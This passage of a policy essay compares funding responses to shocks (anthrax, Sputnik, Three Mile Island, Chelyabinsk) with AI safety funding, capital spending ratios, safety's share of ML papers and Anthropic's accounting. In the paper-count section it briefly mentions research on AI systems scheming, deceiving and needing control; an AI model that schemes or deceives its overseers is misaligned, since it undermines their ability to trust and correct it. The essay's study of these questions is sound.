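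Thomas Birkland studies the shocks themselves, which he calls focusing events. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* defines these as sudden, rare and harmful. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland found that most of the disasters and industrial accidents he studied changed which issues dominated a policy field, but that the effect depended on the event and on who was already organized around the problem. *After Disaster* compares earthquakes with hurricanes, among other events. Engineers and seismologists had long wanted stronger buildings and more research, so after each earthquake they could press for measures they had already worked out. There was no comparable group of experts for hurricanes. On this theory, spending should rise most where a profession has a plan ready.

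The political scientists Baumgartner and Jones found that American policy tends to stay much the same for years and then change dramatically. In their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, they argued that a surge of attention creates institutions that keep the new policy going after the public loses interest. If they are right, spending should jump to a new level and mostly stay there. They also thought the outcome depended on whether people were enthusiastic or critical at the time. Enthusiasm for nuclear power after the Second World War produced a federal agency that promoted it, and criticism in the 1970s led Congress to break that agency up.

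### Grants for health emergencies since 2001

In autumn 2001, weeks after the attacks of 11 September, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and news organizations, and five people died. In January 2002 President George W. Bush signed a $2.9 billion bioterrorism bill. According to *Giants on Clay Feet*, $1.1 billion of it was to improve preparedness, disease surveillance and hospitals' ability to handle a rush of patients.

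Preparedness spending had begun to rise before the attacks. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID-19* recounts that President Bill Clinton pushed for a stockpile of medicines in 1998, reportedly after he read a novel about bioterrorism. In 2000 Congress authorized $50 million for grants to states. But the grants awarded in fiscal year 2002 totaled more than 20 times that amount, far more than the earlier trend can explain.

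Two programmes have provided most of the regular money for state and local preparedness since then. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP), which pays for staff, laboratories and planning at 62 state, local and territorial health departments. The Hospital Preparedness Program (HPP) helps hospitals plan together for disasters. The table shows the grants awarded, in millions of dollars, from the Big Cities Health Coalition's *PAHPA* (2023). The last column adjusts the total for consumer price inflation.

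| Fiscal year | Emergency at the time | PHEP | HPP | Total | Total in 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Anthrax letters | 900 | 130 | 1,030 | about 1,800 |
| 2003 | | 850 | 500 | 1,350 | about 2,300 |
| 2009 | H1N1 influenza | 689 | 362 | 1,051 | about 1,540 |
| 2010 | H1N1 influenza | 698 | 391 | 1,089 | about 1,570 |
| 2011 | | 614 | 353 | 967 | about 1,350 |
| 2014 | Ebola | 612 | 229 | 841 | about 1,110 |
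| 2015 | Ebola | 612 | 232 | 844 | about 1,120 |
| 2020 | COVID-19 | 623 | 232 | 855 | about 1,040 |
| 2022 | COVID-19 | 652 | 232 | 884 | about 950 |
| 2024 | | 654 | 240 | 894 | about 890 |

After inflation, the 2024 grants were worth about 60% less than those of 2003. Grants rose by about 4% for one year during H1N1 and almost no change came with Ebola. From 2020 to 2024 they grew by about 5% while prices rose by about 21%, so the regular preparedness budget lost value during and just after the worst pandemic in a century.

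Congress instead responded to each epidemic with emergency money, which the table leaves out. It approved more than $7 billion for H1N1 in 2009, $5.4 billion for Ebola in 2014 and, according to *Emergence of Arboviruses in the United States*, $1.1 billion for Zika in September 2016. The Zika money came more than 200 days after President Obama asked for it.

This money can buy tests and vaccines, but it is a poor way to build a permanent workforce. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2026), from Trust for America's Health, argues that short-term supplements can't sustain the staff and local relationships that a quick response depends on. The organization campaigns for more public health funding, but its reasoning is sound. A health department that hires an epidemiologist with two-year money has to find other funding when it runs out or let that person go.

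The regular programmes have stopped shrinking in cash terms. *Ready or Not* (McKillop, Farberman and Lieberman, 2026) reports that Congress approved $735 million for PHEP and $307 million for HPP for fiscal 2026. Health departments and hospitals receive somewhat less than these sums. PHEP's $735 million is the same as in 2023, when Trust for America's Health (2024) calculated that the programme had lost about half its value since 2003.

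### Panic and neglect

This pattern is usually called the cycle of panic and neglect. The World Bank helped popularize the term through the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness, which it set up in 2016 after the West African Ebola epidemic. In the preface to the group's 2017 report, *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security*, its chair, Peter Sands, wrote that people become complacent as an outbreak turns into "a fading memory" and return to the subject only when the next one starts. Successful preparation is also hard to show to voters, because the result is that nothing happens.

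The group made 12 recommendations for financing preparedness. One was to measure how vulnerable each country's economy is to epidemics and publish the results, so that investors would favour countries that had prepared. Governments would then have a reason to keep spending between epidemics.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, founded after Ebola to fund vaccine research, opened in 2017 and supported several of the first COVID-19 vaccines. The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, also founded after Ebola as a kind of insurance for poor countries, paid out about $196 million in 2020, after COVID-19 had spread around the world. The World Bank let it close the next year.

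COVID-19 led to much larger plans. In September 2021 the Biden White House proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years on vaccines, tests and early warning, and compared the effort to the Apollo programme. The president asked for about $82 billion over five years in his next budget. Congress funded neither plan. In December 2022 it passed a more modest law that created a White House office for pandemic policy. The World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated that global preparedness needed another $10.5 billion a year. By 2023, donors had pledged about $2 billion in total to the new Pandemic Fund.

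The CDC's core budget stayed between about $6.5 billion and $8 billion from 2011 to 2021, rose in 2022 and 2023, and stood at $9.2 billion in 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). That is about 15% above the top of the earlier range, but prices rose by about a fifth after 2021, so most or all of the increase only kept up with inflation.

Much of the emergency money for COVID-19 was also withdrawn before it could be spent. Congress took back $27 billion in 2023. In March 2025 the Trump administration moved to cancel more than $12 billion in health grants, some of which were due to run until 2026 or 2027. Courts blocked the cancellations for the states that sued. McKillop, Lieberman and Farberman (2025), in *Public Health Infrastructure in Crisis*, report that $8.9 billion of the grant money came from a programme for disease surveillance and laboratories. That is about 12 years of PHEP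 funding. Katherine Wells, the public health director in Lubbock, Texas, told them that six months' notice would have given her time to find ways to keep the work going.

These cancellations were part of a general effort to shrink the federal government, and the administration also wanted to cut the CDC's work on chronic disease, so fading memories don't explain them well. Congress rejected most of the cuts proposed for 2026, but the CDC still lost about 3,600 staff, or 28% of its workforce, between the end of fiscal 2024 and May 2026, according to Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026). An agency can therefore lose much of its capacity even when its budget is stable.

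### Sputnik and the institutions of 1958

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Sputnik hurt nobody, but many Americans concluded that Soviet rockets were better than their own and could carry nuclear weapons to the United States. The launch was a capability shock in the same sense as the AI cases. As with ChatGPT, specialists had less reason to be surprised than the public, because both countries had announced plans to launch satellites in 1955 and the American satellite was already under construction.

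Congress created NASA in July 1958. The agency took over about 8,000 staff and several laboratories from an aeronautics committee founded in 1915. The committee had been spending about $100 million a year, while NASA spent $744 million in fiscal 1961 and $5.9 billion in 1966. Most of that growth followed a second Soviet success, Yuri Gagarin's flight into space in April 1961, and President Kennedy's decision a month later to aim for the Moon. By 1975 NASA's spending had fallen by about two-thirds after inflation, though the agency remained many times larger than the committee it had replaced.

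The Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in February 1958, mainly to work on space and missiles. ARPA soon lost most of its space projects to NASA and the armed forces. It survived by taking on other problems, including computing, and in the 1960s it became one of the main funders of early AI research.

The National Defense Education Act, also from 1958, authorized about $1 billion over four years for student loans, fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. Supporters of federal money for education had been trying to pass such laws for years, and Sputnik won them the votes they needed. Stewart McClure, who worked for the Senate committee responsible, later took credit for the title, which linked education to defence. The student loans, later renamed Perkins loans, continued until 2017.

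### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve stuck open, cooling water escaped, and the operators misunderstood what was happening. The plant released little radiation, but a presidential commission found serious failings in how companies trained and managed their staff. By December the electricity companies that ran reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

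INPO sends teams of experienced engineers and operators to inspect each plant. It grades the plants and shares the results privately among the companies' chief executives, who don't want to look bad in front of one another. The companies pay for this themselves. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, explains that an accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, so even the best-run company had a reason to care how the others behaved. The industry's insurer also considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums.

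Government regulation had been growing before the accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut down a reactor, opened in 1975, and companies had almost stopped ordering new reactors by 1979. But INPO had no real predecessor, and its founders gave the accident as their reason for creating it. INPO passes the tests of timing and stated reason better than NASA does, and it has lasted more than 45 years, so it easily passes the test of duration.

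### The Chelyabinsk meteor

On 15 February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres across exploded near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. Nobody had detected it beforehand. The shock wave broke windows across the city, and about 1,500 people were hurt, mostly by flying glass.

NASA's spending on finding dangerous asteroids doubled soon after the explosion, but it was already growing quickly, so the doubling was not clearly a response. NASA's inspector general reported in 2014 that this budget had grown from $4 million in fiscal 2009 to $40 million in 2014. It had already reached about $20 million in 2012, a fivefold increase before the explosion. President Obama's request for the doubling, in April 2013, was also part of a plan to capture a small asteroid, which engineers had proposed the year before.

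Spending continued to grow after Chelyabinsk. NASA opened a Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016 and was spending about $150 million a year on planetary defence by fiscal 2019. Much of this paid for DART, a spacecraft that NASA crashed into an asteroid in 2022 to change its path. Chelyabinsk probably made these projects easier to defend in Congress, but spending had been growing at least as fast before it.

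### Why some of the growth lasted

These few cases can't establish a general rule, especially since Sputnik and Three Mile Island are famous partly because the response to them lasted. But they give some idea of what protects an institution after the public loses interest.

A legal mandate protects an organization's existence better than its budget. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of nearby asteroids at least 140 metres across by 2020. It provided little money for the search at first, and NASA missed the deadline by a wide margin. Similarly, a 2019 law authorized $385 million a year for the hospital programme, but the awards stayed at $232 million until 2023. The Trump administration's plan to merge or eliminate health agencies, however, conflicted with laws that only Congress can change, and Congress left those agencies in place in its 2026 budget.

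Earmarked money is safer only if it is hard to divert. Congress created the Prevention and Public Health Fund in 2010 to provide steady funding for prevention, then repeatedly spent some of the money on other things. The administration has now proposed abolishing the fund. INPO's members fund it, so a new president or a tight federal budget doesn't directly threaten its income.

An industry that has its own reason to pay or lobby seems to help more. American preparedness spending is a good test because some of it goes to companies and some to health departments. For 2026, Congress approved about $2.95 billion to develop and buy emergency vaccines and drugs and to maintain the national stockpile. That is nearly three times the total for PHEP and HPP. Drug companies profit from these contracts and can lobby for them, as aerospace companies did for NASA. There are also good reasons to stockpile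 vaccines, so lobbying isn't the whole explanation.

Finally, people need to be able to make a career of the work. NASA started with thousands of engineers who already had permanent jobs, and INPO recruited many veterans of the nuclear navy, including its first head, the retired admiral Eugene Wilkinson. State and local health departments were about 80,000 full-time staff short even before COVID-19, according to McKillop and colleagues. The emergency money let them hire quickly, but many of the new jobs depended on temporary grants.

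### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI safety has some of these supports. Europe's AI Office is backed by law and Britain's institute has a long-term budget, but the American center has neither. Philanthropy doesn't depend on a yearly vote, though a fall in AI share prices could shrink it. The field also offers careers. Its researchers can move to a frontier lab if grants run out, whereas few companies want to hire someone to plan for a smallpox attack. Those who move may do less safety work, so the field could lose people in a slump even if none of them lost a job.

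INPO is an attractive model for the frontier labs, because an accident at one could bring strict regulation for all of them. The outside auditors in the White House accord are a step towards that model. But most electricity companies in 1979 were regional monopolies, so they lost little by showing each other their mistakes and could usually pass the cost of safety on to customers. A frontier lab that admits a weakness may lose customers to a rival. The nuclear companies also faced a regulator that could close a plant, and no regulator with that power backs the accord's auditors.

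A more basic difference is that anthrax, Ebola, Three Mile Island and Chelyabinsk all did harm or came close to it. So did the Hugging Face break-in, but most of the AI shocks were successes for the companies that caused them. The Three Mile Island accident didn't attract investors to nuclear power, whereas a startling new model also advertises the company that made it. In Baumgartner and Jones's terms, a capability shock can set off enthusiasm and criticism at the same time. New safety bodies then have to compete for attention and staff with an industry that the same shock helped expand.

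Sputnik is the closest match. It was a technical success that surprised the public, and commentators cited it again when DeepSeek released R1. It is not an encouraging precedent for AI safety, because nearly all the money went to building better technology than the Soviet Union had and training people to build it, and few Americans in 1957 thought the response should be more research on rocket safety.

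ARPA did take on one large project to reduce the danger of nuclear weapons. In 1959 it started Project Vela, which developed seismic stations and satellites to detect nuclear explosions. Better detection made it easier for American officials to accept a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, because they could check whether the Soviet Union was complying. The push for a ban came from public worry about radioactive fallout, not from Sputnik. People had been worried since 1954, when an American test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. But when the government wanted a way to detect tests, ARPA already had the money and staff to work on it.

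## Whether the same shocks grew AI development faster than safety work

Sputnik led to far more spending on building rockets than on making them safe, and AI shocks could be just as lopsided. If a shock doubles safety work but triples spending on AI development, the safety field grows, but safety work per dollar of development falls by a third.

### Safety giving per $1,000 of capital spending

One way to compare safety work with AI development is to divide donors' AI safety giving by the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, the four companies that spend most on data centres. Capital spending covers buildings, equipment and other assets that last for years. The spending totals for 2023 to 2025 come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025) and *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. The 2026 figure is the midpoint of the companies' latest plans at the end of October,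 which totalled $720 billion to $740 billion according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

| Year | Capital spending ($ billions) | Whose safety giving | Amount ($ millions) | Giving per $1,000 of capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 155 | Three main funders, by McAleese's estimate | 80 | $0.52 |
| 2024 | 251 | The same three | 81 | $0.32 |
| 2024 | 251 | Coefficient Giving, by its own figures | 168 | $0.67 |
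| 2025 | 416 | Coefficient Giving | 351 | $0.84 |
| 2026 (expected) | about 730 | Coefficient Giving | over 1,000 | about $1.37 |

In 2024 the three main funders gave almost the same as the year before while capital spending rose by 62%, so the ratio of safety funding to capital spending dropped by more than a third. Since then, Coefficient's commitments have grown about sixfold in two years and capital spending not quite threefold, so the ratio has doubled. Joining the two series would be misleading, because going from McAleese's $111 million for 2024 to Coefficient's 2026 figure would make the ratio appear to triple.

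Multi-year grants inflate the 2026 figure. Spreading the new Redwood and Epoch grants over their full terms would lower it by about $80 million, but Coefficient hasn't published enough detail to correct for the other multi-year grants.

Between January and July 2026, the four companies raised their spending plans for the year by about $80 billion, roughly 80 times what Coefficient expected to commit to AI safety that year.

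A rising ratio also doesn't show how much safety work is enough. The economist Charles Jones told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". His modelling suggests at least 1% of American economic output, or roughly $300 billion a year.

### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio omits safety work that governments and AI companies pay for. Adding the budgets of the British and American institutes would raise the 2026 figure only to about $1.50. The companies' safety spending is harder to add because they don't publish it. McAleese once estimated that four of the companies spent about $32 million a year in total, which is surely too low now. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, guessed that the people in the industry who focus on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

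Capital spending is also a poor measure of AI development. The figures include Amazon's warehouses and the computers behind Google Search and YouTube, and many of the new data centres run finished models for customers. They exclude researchers' pay, the computing power that Microsoft rents from smaller firms, and other big spenders such as Oracle. Epoch AI points out that companies don't disclose how much of their capital spending goes to AI.

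Spending unrelated to AI could explain the whole improvement since 2024. If none of the $155 billion spent in 2023 was for AI, that amount continued unchanged, and everything above it was for AI, then AI spending would be $96 billion in 2024, $261 billion in 2025 and about $575 billion in 2026. Coefficient's giving per $1,000 of AI spending would go from $1.75 to $1.34 and back to $1.74. The assumption is crude, since some of the 2023 money did go to AI, but it shows that safety giving may only have kept pace with AI spending.

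### How ChatGPT changed investment

The New York Times reported on 21 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, that Google's managers had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. It had been developing chatbots for years, so ChatGPT mostly changed how soon it was willing to release one.

Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI on 23 January 2023, reportedly worth $10 billion. Talks about the deal began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Microsoft had already invested in 2019 and 2021, and the Wall Street Journal reported in October 2022 that the two companies were in advanced talks about more money. ChatGPT may still have made the deal larger.

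The data company Crunchbase counted nearly $50 billion in venture funding for AI start-ups in 2023, about 9% more than in 2022, while venture funding as a whole fell by 38%. But without Microsoft's $10 billion investment, the AI total would have fallen too.

Spending on data centres hardly moved at first. Dell'Oro Group's *Microsoft and Google Still in Expansion in 2023* (2023) found that the largest cloud companies' capital spending fell by 2% in the second quarter of 2023. Amazon's finance chief forecast that summer that the company would spend slightly more than $50 billion for the year, down from $59 billion, with extra money for AI only partly offsetting cuts to warehouses and transport (S&P Global, 2023). Meta also spent less. Microsoft was the exception, with a rise of 45%, and Platformonomics suspects that it had sped up in late 2022. Google did not build noticeably faster until more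 than a year after its code red.

ChatGPT's early effect looks even smaller when spending is compared with its 2020–2022 trend. In Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, spending by the largest data-centre companies grew from $97 billion in 2020 to $159 billion in 2022, or 28% a year. At that rate it would have reached about $261 billion in 2024, $334 billion in 2025 and $427 billion in 2026. Actual spending was still below the trend in 2024, at $241 billion, and first passed it in 2025, at $416 billion. However, the pandemic had raised demand for online services in 2020 and 2021, so 28% growth would probably have been hard to sustain without ChatGPT.

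Like safety funders, the cloud companies were slow to increase spending because they lacked the resources to put more money to use. Coefficient was short of grantmakers in 2023, and the cloud companies of chips, electricity and building permits. By the time the companies' spending rose sharply, reasoning models had appeared and AI companies' revenue was growing fast, so ChatGPT doesn't explain all of the increase. DeepSeek R1 briefly made investors doubt that AI needed so many chips, but the four companies still spent 66% more in 2025 than in 2024.

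The Hugging Face break-in and the training pauses of summer 2026 barely affected these plans. The top of the four companies' combined range fell by $5 billion afterwards, because Microsoft had cut its plan by that amount over late deliveries from suppliers. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027 unless the industry seriously slows down. But PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports a November survey in which 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a cut within six months. A cut would raise the safety ratio even if no one did more safety work.

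### Safety's share of AI papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a trained model to find AI safety articles among those with English titles and abstracts. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* found about 30,000 from 2017 to 2022, and *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. The yearly number of safety articles roughly quadrupled over each period, but they made up only about 2% of AI research both times because the rest of AI research was growing too. Both shares are six-year averages, which could hide a recent rise.

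ETO's newer figures give a rough estimate of just under 3% for safety's share of AI research. ETO's *AI safety* reports that American organizations contributed to 11,829 safety articles from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 altogether. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says that nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine made up about 10% of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles. ETO changed how it classifies research in the meantime, so some or all of the increase may not be real.

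ETO's definition is very broad and includes work on fairness and on explaining models' decisions. A narrower count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, covers papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract, separating safety papers from those on fairness, reliability and general abilities.

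| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The jump from 2023 to 2024 fits a response to ChatGPT and GPT-4 well. Papers for ICLR 2023 were due in September 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and papers for ICML 2023 were due in January 2023. So 2024 was the first year that researchers at all three conferences had had time to change subject.

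Researchers may not have changed their aims, though. Once chatbots became the main subject of study, much ordinary research on them started to count as safety work. About a fifth of the safety papers concern alignment training, which includes the methods companies use to make a chatbot helpful enough to sell. Only 34 of the 2,328 papers deal mainly with scheming or deception by AI systems, and nine with controlling systems that may be untrustworthy.

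Most of the growth came from people McAleese's headcount would not include. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organization or funder, compared with only 150 of 954 in 2026. The search missed some links, but far too few to explain the difference. If ChatGPT drew people into safety research, many of them seem to have been academics who never joined the field's organizations.

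*Whose Safety?* (2026) found much the same rise in a different set of conferences, from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. AI ethics stayed at between 5% and 7% throughout, so safety doesn't seem to have grown at its expense. But research on racial harm remained marginal. Of the 3,307 papers on safety or ethics at the study's four machine-learning conferences, 30 focused on race.

### Which column Anthropic belongs in

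When Anthropic (2026) announced its stock market filing in October, it still described itself as an AI safety and research company. It also spends billions of dollars a year training and running some of the world's most capable models. Whether Anthropic is counted under safety work or AI development affects the ratio between them more than any other choice.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on computing power for training models. The table adds whatever part of this spending counts as safety to Coefficient's $351 million, and the rest to the four companies' capital spending.

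| Share of Anthropic's 2025 spending counted as safety | Safety spending per $1,000 of development |
|---|---|
| None | $0.82 |
| 4% | $1.74 |
| 24% | $6.42 |
| All | $24.16 |

The 4% comes from McAleese's estimate of 40 safety staff in a company of more than 1,000, and the 24% comes from the top of his earlier estimate, 40 out of 164. Both percentages are based on the assumption that the company spends as much per safety employee as it does per employee overall. The table also counts some money twice, since Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon and Google.

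Counting all of Anthropic as safety would be absurd, because most of what it spends on chips to serve paying customers would be counted as growth in safety work. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that computing cost the company $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier.

Anthropic's S-1 filing supports treating the company as a developer. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as showing that the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, that it tells investors it will lose to rivals if it fails, and that it won't slow down unless the whole industry does. Anthropic did delay training a powerful model over security concerns, so it isn't indifferent to safety, but it is still a developer. The most sensible count therefore includes its safety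 teams as safety and everything else as development.

Anthropic affects both AI development and safety funding, because its success also creates donors. Its founders' pledge was worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to the news site KSL.com. If they gave a twentieth of that to AI safety over ten years, that would be about $560 million a year, more than half of what Coefficient expected to commit in 2026. Those gifts should count as safety funding when charities receive them, but the money exists only because investors expect Anthropic to keep building more powerful AI.

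### Whether safety advocates should welcome early shocks

Some people who worry about AI have argued that startling releases are good for safety. Sam Altman made a version of this case for OpenAI in "Planning for AGI and beyond" in February 2023. A month earlier Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the feedback training behind ChatGPT, argued that holding such methods back would lead people to underestimate AI for longer and make the eventual change more abrupt. The argument has four premises:

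1. Companies will eventually build very powerful AI whether or not the public sees it coming.
2. Most people take the danger seriously only once they have seen what AI can do.
3. An early response is worth more, because today's systems are weak enough for people to survive mistakes, and a research field takes years to grow.
4. A public release doesn't speed up development much, or else the speed-up now makes progress slower later.

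The cases partly support the second premise. Public concern jumped after ChatGPT, and Coefficient Giving cites rapid progress as a reason to give more. But a book and conversations with researchers persuaded Open Philanthropy in 2015, before AlphaGo. The third premise is plausible, given how long funders took to hire grantmakers.

Most of the disagreement is about speed. Altman argued that it is safer to use chips for AI as they appear than to let a "compute overhang", a stock of chips not yet used for AI, build up. With a large enough stock, someone could later train a vastly stronger model all at once. The argument holds only if AI progress doesn't cause companies to make more chips. It plainly does, judging by the capital spending of 2024 to 2026. Altman himself was seeking trillions of dollars for chip factories by February 2024, according to the Wall Street Journal.

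Releases also attract competitors. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google in February 2023, "I want people to know that we made them dance." The pause letter that March criticized an "out-of-control race". In an essay on OpenAI's plan that month, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gave both the case for early alarms and the objection that OpenAI was using up time that safety researchers needed. Anthropic had acted on a similar worry when it kept a first version of Claude, trained by spring 2022, for research instead of releasing it. OpenAI caused the shock a few months later.

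A simple calculation shows what an early shock has to achieve. Suppose the number of safety researchers grows by a factor of $g$ each year and there are $T$ years left before AI becomes dangerous. A shock multiplies the number of researchers by $m$ but brings the danger forward by $d$ years. The total amount of research done in time goes up only if

$m > (g^T - 1) / (g^{T-d} - 1)$

If staff grow at McAleese's rate of 21% a year and ten years are left, losing one year cancels out a 26% increase in staff, and losing two cancels out a 59% increase. If five years are left, losing two cancels out a doubling of staff. McAleese's 2025 count of technical staff was about 25% higher than his 2022 model predicted. If ChatGPT caused all of that excess, and ten years remained, the extra staff made up for about one year of lost time.

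Nobody knows how many years ChatGPT took from the time available for safety research, if any. The calculation also treats all research as equally useful whenever it happens. People who share Christiano's view can reply that researchers learn more from powerful models than from weak ones, so a later year of work may be as useful as several earlier ones. The objection that shocks speed up AI development is weaker for incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, which drew attention to the danger without giving competitors a new product to copy.
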